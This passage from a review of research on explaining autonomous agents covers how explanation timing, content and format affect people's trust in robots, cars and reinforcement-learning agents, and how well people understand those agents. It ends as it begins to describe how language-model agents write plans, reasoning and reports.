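All the measures were ratings. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17, both statistically reliable differences. Without any explanation, the medians were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, and neither differed reliably from the medians with either type of explanation. The experiment is evidence that the shorter, contrastive explanations were better than the full ones, but not that they were better than no explanation.

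Participants also judged whether the system had done what it should. At the end, everyone saw both explanations of each action and said which they preferred.

| Action | Preferred explanation | Belief that the action was right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes out the ingredients | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Robot mixes by hand | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
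| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Drone with a low battery goes to charge | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Drone hands over supplies | No reliable preference | No reliable difference |
| Drone goes to collect supplies | No reliable preference | No reliable difference |

For the spatula and the charging station, people preferred the full explanation when they saw both, but people given it were less convinced that the action was right than people given no explanation. Asking people only which explanation they liked would not have revealed this.

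Winikoff suggests that explanations may reduce trust when they are too long or complex. Length alone doesn't fit the pattern well, because the full explanations for these two actions had four parts each, while those for the last two had about seven and didn't measurably reduce trust. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), an earlier study, also gives evidence against length alone as the cause. It asked people to rank five explanations of why a phone assistant had bought a bus ticket. The favourite combined beliefs with preferences, such as the bus being the fastest way home, and was longer than two of the others.

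The content may matter more. Winikoff and Sidorenko found that including a preference multiplied the odds of people favouring an explanation by about 11, but none of the six full explanations in the 2026 experiment included one. Much of what they did include was obvious, such as the robot's goal of making pancakes, and people may wonder why a system is telling them this. There was also a possible contradiction, because the drone's full explanation for going to charge included the statement that it had received no new requests, when it had just accepted a request to guide a rescuer. But the explanations for the last two actions named the wrong task without a similar effect.

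The two negative results could also be due to chance. Their p-values were about 0.01, which is weaker evidence when there were six actions to test.

Random assignment supports the comparison between groups, but the descriptions limit what we can conclude about explanations in general. They often included the reason for the agent's behaviour. For example, everyone read that the robot had no mixer, so even the group without an explanation could already tell the cause. The agents also always acted sensibly, so any increase in trust looked like an improvement. A test of whether explanations help people judge an agent would need to include bad decisions too, and check that trust falls when it should.

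### Trust after a failure

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, people bet on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, which can reveal more than a rating. Failures made the robot seem less reliable, but later successes restored people's confidence in it without any explanation. An experiment on whether explanations repair trust therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same later performance but no explanations.

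Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, included such a group in a firefighting game with 38 players. During the game, the player's robot teammate declined to help immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but recovered better over the rest of the mission when the robot had given one. The robot was explaining a choice of priorities, so the result may not apply to explanations of mistakes, such as dropping an object.

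When a robot makes an actual mistake, its reaction can also affect how serious the failure seems. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people's views of grasping and planning errors depended strongly on whether the robot showed awareness of the error and how it responded. People who considered grasping errors most severe often took them as a sign of basic incompetence, while those who considered freezing most severe mainly objected to the interruption. Explaining the cause may reassure the first group, but the second may care more about how soon the robot starts moving again.

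## Do people benefit more from an explanation before or after an agent acts?

When a delivery robot finds a door locked, it can tell its owner "the door is locked, so I will take the long corridor" before it turns back, or "the door was locked, so I took the long corridor" once it has arrived. Both messages give the same cause and action, but an owner who hears the first can still send someone with a key, or at least expect the delay.

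The formal definition in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) implies that whether an explanation counts as early depends on which event it explains. The robot's first message, for example, comes after it finds the door locked but before it turns back. Most experiments measure timing relative to the agent's own action.

### Four drives in a simulator

Du, Haspiel and colleagues, in *Look who's talking now* (2019), compared the two timings directly. They put 32 people in a simulated car that drove itself and never needed them to take over. Each person went on four drives of six to eight minutes. On every drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing its route or pulling over for a police car. The drives differed in what a recorded voice told the person:

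- nothing
- an explanation 7 seconds before each action, such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- an explanation within 1 second after each action, such as "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- an explanation in advance, followed 7 seconds later by a request to approve the action

People rated their trust in the car after each drive. They trusted it more when it explained its actions in advance than when it explained them afterwards (p = .018, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time) or not at all (p = .013). But the average rating across both kinds of explanation was not reliably different from the rating for no explanation. The researchers conclude that explaining an action raises trust only if the explanation comes first.

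The other ratings give less support to advance explanations. Anxiety and workload did not differ reliably between the drives. People liked the car with advance explanations better than the silent one, but Du and colleagues report no reliable difference in liking between advance and late explanations. They still count their hypothesis about liking as supported.

*Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018) reported early results from eight people in the same experiment, so it isn't independent evidence. Average trust was 5.9 out of 7 with advance explanations and 5.6 on each of the other three drives, and none of the differences was reliable.

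The experiment's main weakness is that the events differed between drives. With advance explanations, the car slowed down for an oversized vehicle, avoided heavy traffic and pulled over for a police car. With late explanations, it changed lanes around a truck that had stopped abruptly and for a police car on the shoulder, and avoided a road hazard. A sudden lane change may be more alarming than slowing down, regardless of when the explanation comes. Du and colleagues varied the order of the drives, but this doesn't solve the problem because each set of events always came with the same explanation timing.

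At the end, people also ranked the four methods by how much they had trusted the car with each one. They ranked advance explanations and permission requests above late explanations and silence (p < .001 for each comparison). Because the question described each method and asked about it directly, the events probably affected the rankings less, but the rankings may reflect people's opinions about when a car should explain its actions more than how each method affected them during the drive.

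### The disagreement among earlier driving studies

Du and colleagues wanted to find out why some earlier studies had found that explanations increased trust or acceptance and others had not. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked by itself in emergencies. A voice alert came about one second before the car braked. The timing was the same for everyone who heard an alert, and only the content varied:

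| Alert | Result |
|---|---|
| "Car is braking" | Drivers ran over the edge of the road most often (2.8 times on average) |
| "Obstacle ahead" | Drivers felt best |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | Drivers ran over the edge least often (1.1 times) but felt worst |

Drivers also accepted the system more when the alert mentioned the obstacle. Of the six driving measures, which included collisions and speeding, only the number of times drivers ran over the edge differed reliably. Still, the experiment is evidence that an alert's content can matter even when its timing stays the same, and that the message people like least may help them most.

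Du and colleagues compare this study with three others. Koo and colleagues (2016) found that advance alerts made drivers less anxious and more favourable towards the car. Forster and colleagues (2017) found that people trusted a car more when it announced what it was about to do. Körber and colleagues (2018) gave the explanation after the car had asked the driver to take over. Their participants felt they understood the reason better, but their trust did not reliably increase.

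Timing could account for this pattern, since only the late explanation failed to raise trust. But Körber and colleagues' explanations also differed in content, because they covered why the driver had to do something the car could not. Explaining a limitation may fail to raise trust no matter when the explanation is given. The disagreement over anxiety also remains, because Du and colleagues did not find the drop that Koo and colleagues reported in 2016. Du and colleagues suggest that their passengers had less to be anxious about because they weren't driving at all, whereas the drivers in the earlier study still controlled part of the car.

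### Asking for permission

On the fourth drive, the car acted only if the person approved. People rated it as less trustworthy (p = .04), less likable and less intelligent than when it just explained its action in advance. Du and colleagues had expected the extra control to produce the most trust. In the final ranking, however, permission requests did about as well as advance explanations.

Du and colleagues suggest that a car that asks for permission may seem unable to decide for itself, and that frequent decisions may be tiring. Workload was higher on the drive with permission requests, but the difference was not reliable. The choice of events may also have contributed. One request was "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", which suggests that the car had trouble seeing the road. None of the three messages on the drive with advance explanations suggested such difficulty.

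Permission requests also had little chance to be useful in this experiment, because the car's proposals were always reasonable and riders had no bad ones to veto. The power to refuse might be worth the interruption in a car that sometimes makes mistakes.

### A robot that reports failures early

In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues studied explanations of failures by showing 186 people videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray. Each video showed one of three failures: the screw bin was empty, someone moved the bin, or the tray was out of reach. Each participant saw every failure once and each of three kinds of report once, in varying combinations, which avoids the problem with Du and colleagues' events.

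The robot ran on a behaviour tree, a program that breaks a task into smaller and smaller steps. To let it report problems early, the researchers added checks of the assumptions behind the steps, such as whether an object was within reach. If a check failed, the robot reported the problem before trying a step that would probably fail. Without the checks, it could not report a problem until a step failed, and it then either named the failed step or said only that it could not complete its task.

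| | Early report | Late report | Late, with no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.47 | 4.08 | 3.66 |
| Correct cause: bin empty | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| Correct cause: bin moved | 73% | 57% | 59% |
| Correct cause: tray out of reach | 81% | 39% | 33% |
| People who preferred it | 127 | 49 | 7 |

Early reports led to reliably better diagnoses than late ones for all three failures. All the differences in trust were reliable too. The late report beat the one with no reason for two of the failures, but not when someone had moved the bin. (Three people preferred none of the reports as they stood.)

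These differences are large, but the reports differed in content as well as timing. The early reports gave the cause, while the late ones gave only the action that had failed. For example, when the bin was empty, a late report might be that the robot could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one, with no mention of the empty bin.

The late report probably misled people by mentioning detection. When the bin was empty, 52% of those who heard the late report wrongly answered that the robot could not detect the screws in the bin, compared with 5% of those who heard no reason.

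A report given after a failure can still include the cause. The robot could have tried to pick up a screw, failed, and then reported that the bin was empty. In a study by Das and colleagues, participants got better at naming faults when an explanation given after the failure included its cause. Much of the gain in correct diagnoses could therefore come from the explanation's content rather than its timing.

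The robot in the videos also reacted sooner with the checks, responding as soon as it noticed a problem instead of carrying on until a step failed. One participant complained that, without the checks, it stood still for quite a while before reporting anything. The robot may have seemed more trustworthy because of the better information, the quicker reaction, or both.

People's ratings of a report's timing can also depend on its content. The two kinds of late report came at the same point, but people agreed more that the robot had explained the problem "at an appropriate time" when it gave a reason (4.35 out of 7, against 3.76). There was no reliable difference in whether they thought the robot should have reported the problem sooner.

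### Separating the warning from the explanation

An advance explanation also works as a warning. Du and colleagues' passengers might have trusted the car just as much if it had only beeped 7 seconds before each action. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) tested warnings and explanations separately. Its 23 participants played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards a construction zone where they had to take over. A beep 15 seconds before the zone always signalled the handover. Some drives added an announcement 30 seconds before the zone, an explanation of the danger ahead, or both. The explanation came with the early announcement if there was one, and otherwise straight after the beep.

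Participants ranked the four versions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The table gives the average ranks.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Beep only, 15 seconds ahead** | 3.61 | 2.83 |
| **Early announcement, 30 seconds ahead** | 1.87 | 1.70 |

The early announcement improved the rank by 1.74 places without an explanation and by 1.13 places with one, and both improvements were reliable. Adding an explanation improved the rank by 0.78 places after a beep alone and by 0.17 places after an early announcement, but neither improvement was reliable. People seem to have valued the extra time more than the explanation.

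The explanation may even have used up some of that time. Participants rated how rushed they felt, with higher numbers meaning more rushed. The average was 2.5 when they heard the early announcement without an explanation and 5.4 when the explanation came early. It was 5.5 when the explanation followed the beep and 6.6 with only the beep. The researchers tested only whether the four versions differed overall, so the comparison between the two early versions is tentative.

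Trust did not differ reliably between the versions. The pandemic stopped the study at 23 people instead of the planned 48, and all of them were under 30. The results cover people's opinions but not how safely they took over. The study concerned a person's next action, while Du and colleagues' passengers had nothing to do. A passenger may have less use for a warning and more interest in the reason.

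A clean test of timing would keep the events, the agent's behaviour and the stated cause the same, and change only when people hear the explanation. It would also include messages without a reason at both times, to measure the effect of the warning by itself. For the delivery robot at the locked door, the four messages could be:

| | Before turning back | After turning back |
|---|---|---|
| **No reason** | "I am about to turn back." | "I have turned back." |
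| **With the reason** | "The door is locked, so I am about to turn back." | "The door is locked, so I have turned back." |

The verb has to change from future to past tense, but the cause and the action stay the same. If the early messages work better in both rows, people benefit from hearing about the action sooner. If they work better only in the second row, people benefit from hearing the reason sooner. The researchers would also have to assign the messages at random and wait equally long after each message before asking their questions, since people might otherwise forget one message more than another.

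Du and colleagues' experiment did not test messages that gave no reason, and it did not keep the events the same across conditions. LeMasurier and colleagues' experiment did not test a late report that named the cause.

### More trust or better-placed trust

Even a clean test could mislead if it measures only how much people trust the agent, because more trust doesn't always help them. Trust is well placed if people accept an agent's good decisions and reject its bad ones. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 90% of decisions instead of 70%, whether the decisions are good or bad. The share of decisions that people judge correctly then rises from 62% to 74% if 80% of the agent's decisions are good, but falls from 46% to 42% if only 40% are good.

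Neither experiment can show whether advance explanations help people tell a good agent from a bad one, because Du and colleagues' car always acted reasonably and LeMasurier and colleagues' robot always failed. Participants may have had good reason to trust the robot more when it reported problems early, since it did detect them sooner, but they never had to decide whether to rely on it for another task.

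In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) had 303 people use an AI system, varying whether its performance was biased and when it gave explanations. Explanations seemed most valuable beforehand when the system was biased, and afterwards when it was not. People who received both tended to feel that they trusted the system as much as it deserved, even though some of the content was repeated.

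This result is only indirect evidence about agents, because the abstract describes a system with or without bias in its performance, not one that carries out a series of actions. People also rated how well placed their own trust was, and they can be confident about this but wrong. An objective measure would count how often people followed the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

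Another way to test trust is to make some of the explanations false. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a simulated car explained each action as it happened, and some explanations were wrong about the reason or about both the action and the reason. Repeating this with explanations given before or after the action would show when people are better at noticing errors. People can compare an explanation with what the car did only after it acts, but an explanation given beforehand may leave them time to prevent a mistake.

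### When early explanations are impossible or distracting

An agent can explain an action in advance only if it can predict the action. Wiehr and colleagues point out that a car can't realistically predict 30 seconds ahead that someone nearby will run a red light. It could, however, get the location of a construction zone from a map, or a warning about an erratic driver from other cars that have already encountered one. LeMasurier and colleagues' robot could detect in advance only the problems its designers had written checks for, and it would have to report any other failure after it happened.

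*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a way to explain an autonomous ship's manoeuvres before they happen. The software simulates the ship and the vessels around it in 5-second steps, running the collision-avoidance planner after each one. It generates an explanation at the first point where the planner would depart from the autopilot's course or speed. If it finds no such point, it stops at a time limit, beyond which the predictions become less reliable. The researchers relied partly on expert opinion in choosing to explain manoeuvres early, so that supervisors have time to respond. They did not compare this with explaining manoeuvres later.

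An explanation given before an action can still come too late to use. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues had 17 people play a game in which a brief cue told them which colour of coin to collect. Players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the cue. If drivers need about as long, the 7 seconds in Du and colleagues' experiment gave them enough time to hear a short message and prepare, but the one second in Koo and colleagues' experiment did not. Drivers may react faster to an emergency than players do to a cue in a game, and a longer explanation would take more time to understand. A car that has to brake immediately should do so and explain afterwards.

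Even when there is time, an explanation can distract people from what they need to do. One participant in Wiehr and colleagues' study knew from the beep that it was time to take over, but forgot while listening to the explanation. Eight of the 23 participants complained that the early announcement with an explanation took too long or contained too much information.

Frequent explanations may cause similar problems. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), 12 people compared ways for a robot to explain how it was avoiding obstacles. Their average trust was 3.81 with moderately frequent explanations and 3.49 with very frequent ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *When2Talk* (2026) notes that perceived risk and driving difficulty also affect how people judge a car's explanations,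 so the best frequency on an empty road may be too high in heavy traffic.

An agent that reports every possible problem early will raise false alarms. If the delivery robot warned its owner before each trip that the door might be locked, four out of five warnings would be followed by a trip with no delay, and the owner might start ignoring them. If it waited until it reached the door, every warning would be correct, but the owner would have less time to find another way to deliver the parcel. Some of LeMasurier and colleagues' participants were willing to accept a later warning. One thought it made sense for a robot to look for a solution itself before reporting a problem.

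## Do explanations of the future help people understand a learned agent?

A forecast is of little use to a delivery robot's owner who can't understand it. Someone who sees a forecast of 7 points at step 4 may still not know which corridor the robot will take. Researchers can test whether people understand such explanations by asking them to predict an agent's behaviour or identify its goal, but few have done so. Of the 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) in a survey by Milani and colleagues, only 16 included user studies, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

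### Tests with right answers

Many user studies only ask people how satisfied they are or how well they feel they understand. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings show what people think of an explanation but not whether they can use it. They recommend tests like these:

| Test | Example for the robot | Main weakness |
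|---|---|---|
| Next action | "Which corridor will it take?" | Can be easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a long task |
| Overall goal | "Is it trying to save time or to avoid doors?" | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | "Where is it heading in the next few steps?" | Nobody has an agreed way to determine the right answer |
| Counterfactual | "What would have to change for it to take the long corridor?" | Finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computation |

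These tests work only if the explanation doesn't contain the answer. A forecast that names the robot's next action would make a next-action test pointless, and a counterfactual explanation usually answers the counterfactual question. Researchers may therefore have to leave out the information an owner would most want. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to find out how much people can guess without one.

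### Identifying Ms. Pacman's goal

Towers and colleagues chose to test overall goals, because an agent learns to maximise its total reward and not to make any particular next move. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. Each agent had a different goal:

- eat dots (1 point for each)
- eat energy pills, and the ghosts that the pills make edible (1 point for each)
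- survive (half a point for each step)
- lose a life (minus half a point for each step alive)

One hundred people each answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. Every question showed a moment from the game with an explanation, and people picked one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past situations | A video of what the agent did next in a similar position | 53.0% |
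| Expected rewards | Text and a chart covering the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A description in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | A picture highlighting what affected the next action | 22.5% |

The clips were the only explanation that gave better-than-chance accuracy for every goal. But accuracy with the clips still ranged from 69.3% for pills and ghosts to 40.5% for dots, where people chose pills and ghosts about as often as the right answer.

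With the reward summaries, people identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but they did little better than chance on the other three. Only that agent received negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. With descriptions of the next action, accuracy was 46.5% for the survival goal and near chance for the rest. The survival result was partly due to people favoring the answer "survive", which they gave 36% of the time across all four goals. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

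Most participants could not identify goals consistently. With the clips, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right. With each of the other explanations, between 5 and 9 did. About 5 in 100 would by guessing alone.

The two methods designed to explain the future did best, but the experiment can't show that information about the future was the reason, because the methods also differed in medium. Only the clips used video, which let people watch the agent play for several seconds. The clips were also recordings of the past, so people had to use them to make their own forecasts. Testing a written account of the same events, or a video of what had led up to each moment, would help separate the effect of the medium from that of the content.

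Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. People were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers, but only 38% of those answers were right. With the clips, accuracy rose from 31% when people were unconfident to 60% when they were very confident. With descriptions of the next action, it fell from 29% to 21%. (These figures leave out the few answers that people marked "very unconfident".)

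People's ratings of the explanations also did not reflect how well they did with them. They rated their understanding at 3.56 out of 5 for the clips and 3.50 for descriptions of the next action, although their accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. The reward summaries got the lowest rating, 3.01, but the second-best results. Several participants found the task or the explanations confusing, so clearer instructions might have improved some of the scores.

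### The same policy in four formats

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) varied the format of an explanation while keeping its content the same. A simulated car drove along a highway by following a small decision tree, which chose each action through a few yes-or-no questions about the situation. The 231 participants received this policy as a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified text with a clearer layout, or a short program. Each format gives people the rule they need to work out what the car will do, although none is itself a forecast.

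Participants watched four short videos and predicted the car's next few actions, first without the explanation and then with it. They also rated their confidence in each answer, which the researchers converted to a number c from 0.2 to 1. With d equal to 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the score was

score = (sum of c × d with the explanation) − (sum of c × d without it)

A person gains 1.4 points by changing a wrong answer held with confidence 0.6 to a right one held with confidence 0.8, and loses points by becoming more confident in a wrong answer.

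People with the tree made reliably more correct predictions than people with either text. On the score that includes confidence, both the tree and the program beat the simplified text. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. If format alone can change how well people predict an agent, it may also account for much of the difference between explanations in the Ms. Pacman study.

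The best format also depended on the reader. People with little computer science experience made better predictions with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. More experienced people had a weaker preference for text over the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. Whether people considered themselves visual or verbal learners made no reliable difference. The study also tested the effect of first impressions by showing some participants an introductory video in which the car crashed and others one in which it finished safely. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude toward the car but used the explanations just as well.

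Every participant answered the same questions twice, and every group received an explanation. Because people may improve on a second attempt even without an explanation, the experiment is better evidence about which format works best than about how much explanations help.

### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual describes a change that would have left the agent's choice the same, whereas a counterfactual describes one that would have altered it. Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024), in *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced backward and forward semifactuals for reinforcement learning agents. A backward semifactual changes the recent past, which leads to a different present state with the same outcome. A forward semifactual starts from the present and describes a possible later state with the same outcome. The outcome can be anything that depends on the state,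 but in their experiments it was the agent's next action.

Looking back, the delivery robot could tell its owner, "Even if the door had been open on only 60 of my last 100 trips, I would still take the short corridor." Looking ahead, it could say, "Even if I find the door locked on my next ten trips, I will still take the short corridor." Both statements are true because the robot switches routes only when the door is open on fewer than half of its trips.

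Gajcin and colleagues wrote two programs to find such cases, SGRL-Rewind for the past and SGRL-Advance for the future. Both use an evolutionary search:

1. Start from the agent's state a few steps ago (Rewind) or from its current state (Advance). The experiments used a limit of three steps.
2. Generate 24 sequences of actions and run them in a simulator.
3. Keep the resulting states in which the agent would still choose the action in question.
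4. Score those states on four properties.
5. Combine and alter the best sequences to make new ones, and repeat for 25 generations.
6. Return the states that offer the best trade-offs, meaning that no other state is better on one property without being worse on another.

The scores favour states that are only a few steps away and that the agent could reach by acting much as it normally does. They also favour unlikely events and paths on which the agent's choice could easily have changed. These last two properties make the explanation more informative; for example, an owner learns more from "even if the door is locked ten times" than from "even if the door is open".

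Gajcin and colleagues tested the explanations by dividing 90 people into three groups and showing them nine examples from a small grid world. The agent had to shoot a dragon, sometimes after chopping down an obstacle, and the semifactuals explained why it had not chopped or shot. People then predicted the agent's next action in new situations without any explanation.

| Source of the semifactuals | Correct predictions |
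|---|---|
| SGRL-Advance (forward) | 77.58% |
| SGRL-Rewind (backward) | 75.00% |
| S-GEN, a method for explaining single decisions | 68.62% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the forward version's lead of 2.6 percentage points could easily be chance. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show that semifactuals help people predict an agent. It does come closer than the Ms. Pacman study to comparing past and future content in the same format. Gajcin and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to show the benefits of their methods.

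### Naming the danger on the other route

People may find it easier to predict an agent if they know what it is avoiding. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra network for each source of reward, such as the goal or a staircase. Each of these "influence predictors" learns from the agent's experience without affecting its behaviour. For source c, the training target is

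U(s, a) = |reward from c| + γ max U(s′, a′)

The absolute value makes a large penalty count as a strong influence. If a user asks why the agent didn't go up, the system simulates both routes, averages each influence along each route, and describes any clear difference in a sentence. The answer might be that going up would take the agent close to the stairs and that going down "feels safer".

The formula measures how close a danger is, not how likely the agent is to run into it, because the maximum always selects the action that leads most directly to the danger. Suppose the delivery robot loses 20 points for falling down the stairs and γ is 0.9. The influence of the stairs is 20 for a step over the edge and 14.6 three steps earlier, even if the robot never falls. The robot might therefore cite the stairs as a reason to avoid the long corridor even though it chose the short one to save time.

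Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked for such mismatches by choosing actions from the predictors alone. In a grid world, these actions matched the agent's 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was strong.

They then asked 81 people to predict whether the agent would go up or down around some obstacles to reach a green square. Some of the coloured shapes on the way were dangerous, but participants did not know which. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, and then showed them the agent's choice with one of three explanations or none. They tested what people had learned in two more rounds.

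| Explanation | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 18 of 21 people (86%) |
| Average Q-values for the two routes | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map of expected reward | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically reliable, so the advantage over the Q-values and the heat map is uncertain. The experiential explanations named the dangerous shape, which was the one fact people needed in the later rounds, while someone who saw average Q-values of 9.84 and 9.66 still had to work out what made the routes different. When people gave reasons for their predictions, 71% of the experiential group drew on the kinds of information in their explanation, compared with 28% of the Q-value group and 21% of the heat-map group.

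The researchers also built a version for the survival game Crafter, in which an explanation can include the tools and materials the agent will pursue next. They checked that the predictors matched the agent's value estimates but did not test these longer explanations on people.

### Showing both futures

A video can show the rejected route directly. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, present COViz, which simulates two futures from the same moment. In the version they tested, a green car takes the agent's preferred action. A red outline takes the second-best action once and then follows the agent's policy for seven steps. To choose which moments to show, COViz compares the values of the states where the two futures end:

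importance = |V(end of chosen future) − V(end of rejected future)|

The length of the simulation affects what people see. A seven-step video of the delivery robot would show a delivery at step 4 if the robot took the short corridor, but no delivery if it took the long one, which takes 8 steps. Highway driving had a different problem: when the researchers selected moments by the gap between Q-values, the car usually returned to its original path right after the forced action, so the two futures looked almost identical.

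Amitai and colleagues trained three agents that received different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants compared pairs of these rewards and judged which one mattered more to the agent. Some saw COViz, some saw charts that split the Q-values by source of reward, and some saw both. In the first experiment, another group saw only clips of the agent driving.

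| What people saw | Experiment 1 (115 people) | Experiment 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward charts | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward charts | 64% | 63% |

The combination reliably beat everything else in both experiments. This makes sense because an agent may change lanes for the reward of changing lanes or for the reward of being in the right-hand lane and, unlike a video, a chart can show which. Amitai and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people understood an agent reliably better than a control group only if they had both saliency maps and reward charts.

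It is less clear that either method helps much alone. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than guessing, but a random choice between two rewards would be right half the time, so only the two methods together beat chance unless people also had a third answer to choose from.

People didn't necessarily like the explanations that helped them. In the second experiment, where everyone saw all three versions, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last and 28 ranked COViz first. Everyone saw the combination after the other two versions, so practice may have improved their results with it. But practice can't explain the combination's success in the first experiment, where each person saw only one version.

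### Showing the world the agent needed

Singh and colleagues also started from an action the agent hadn't taken when they made the pictures that helped people find out why it had failed to make coffee. An ordinary world model can predict the result of that action, and their reverse world model works back from the result. The reverse model learns from the same recordings as the ordinary one, played in reverse.

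The pictures helped most when someone had moved an ingredient or tool that the agent needed. In that case, 86% of people with the pictures found the cause, compared with 33% of those without. When something blocked the object, the figures were 62% and 27%.

Participants were explaining a failure that had already happened, so the study shows that predictions can help people understand what an agent did. Singh and colleagues expect that people could also use the pictures to control an agent, for instance by unlocking a door for it, but they did not test this.

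### Including what may happen

A forecast for several robots has to account for the different orders in which they may finish their tasks. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes a method for robots that act independently, without a shared clock. The method simulates many runs and separates the tasks that must follow a given task from those that might come before or after it. If a user asks what the robots do after task C, the answer could be that they will complete D and E and may also complete B.

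Twenty-one people used such explanations to answer questions about when robots would do a task, why they would not do it and what they would do next. Each person answered six questions with these explanations and six with a version that listed only the tasks and conditions that were certain. They got reliably more answers right with the explanations that included uncertain items, and took no longer. They also rated these explanations higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust.

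The comparison version pooled separate accounts of each robot, so it could leave out how one robot's task depended on another's. Some of the improvement may come from information about these dependencies rather than from the word "may". The word is also vague. "I may have to turn back" would be true of the delivery robot whether the chance of a locked door was 20% or 80%, and the owner might plan differently in each case.

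### Why the choice of test matters

The same explanation can succeed on one test and fail on another. A description of the agent's next action would tell people the answer in a next-action test, but people who saw one did little better than guessing when asked to identify Ms. Pacman's goal. People shown SARFA saliency maps did no better than guessing on the goal test, although Puri and colleagues found that the maps helped club players solve chess puzzles. Knowing which pieces matter now helps someone solve a puzzle, but a goal explains behaviour over a whole game.

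Comparing agents requires different knowledge from predicting their actions. People who watched Amir and Amir's summaries could often pick the better of two Pacman players, but a viewer may notice that one player survives longer without knowing where it will go next. Participants in Amitai and colleagues' study had to judge what each agent valued. They could have judged this correctly and still mispredicted an agent's next turn, which also depends on the traffic.

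Whether people can see an explanation during the test also affects what the test measures. Towers and colleagues showed one with every question, so they measured how well people could interpret it. Gajcin and colleagues removed the explanations and measured what people had learned about the agent from earlier examples. An owner who reads a forecast before each trip needs to be able to interpret it, but someone who shares a corridor with the robot and has no time to read needs to have already learned how it behaves.

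Easy settings can hide differences between explanations. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' study, more than half of the people given no explanation got both test rounds right. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers had applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement-learning agents only in simple settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games.

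Gyevnar and Towers suggest a more practical test for people who work alongside an agent: measure how much the team gets done and how often its members get in each other's way. A forecast could be useful if it kept a person and a robot from meeting in a narrow corridor, even if it never improved the person's guesses about the robot's goal. People can do well on such a test without any explanation, so it too would need a comparison group that worked with the same robot but received no forecasts.

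## What changes when the agent is a language model that writes its own plans and reports?

A language-model agent writes text as it works, and much of that text reads like an explanation, whereas researchers have to build an explanation method for a robot that learned its route by Q-learning. The agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called a harness. In each round, the model writes reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The harness carries out the call and adds the result, called the observation, to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the model writes a final message instead of another call.

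Suppose the delivery robot's owner asks such an agent to change the robot's program so that it checks the caretaker's locking times before choosing a corridor. The agent might write three texts that the owner could treat as explanations:

| Text | Example | What the owner can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, before the work | "I will read the route program, add a timetable check and run the tests." | The request, and later the log of actions |
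| Reasoning, during the work | "The timetable is in UTC, so I need to convert the times." | The observation just before it and the action just after it |
| Report, after the work | "The robot now checks the timetable. All tests pass." | The log, the changed files and a new run of the tests |

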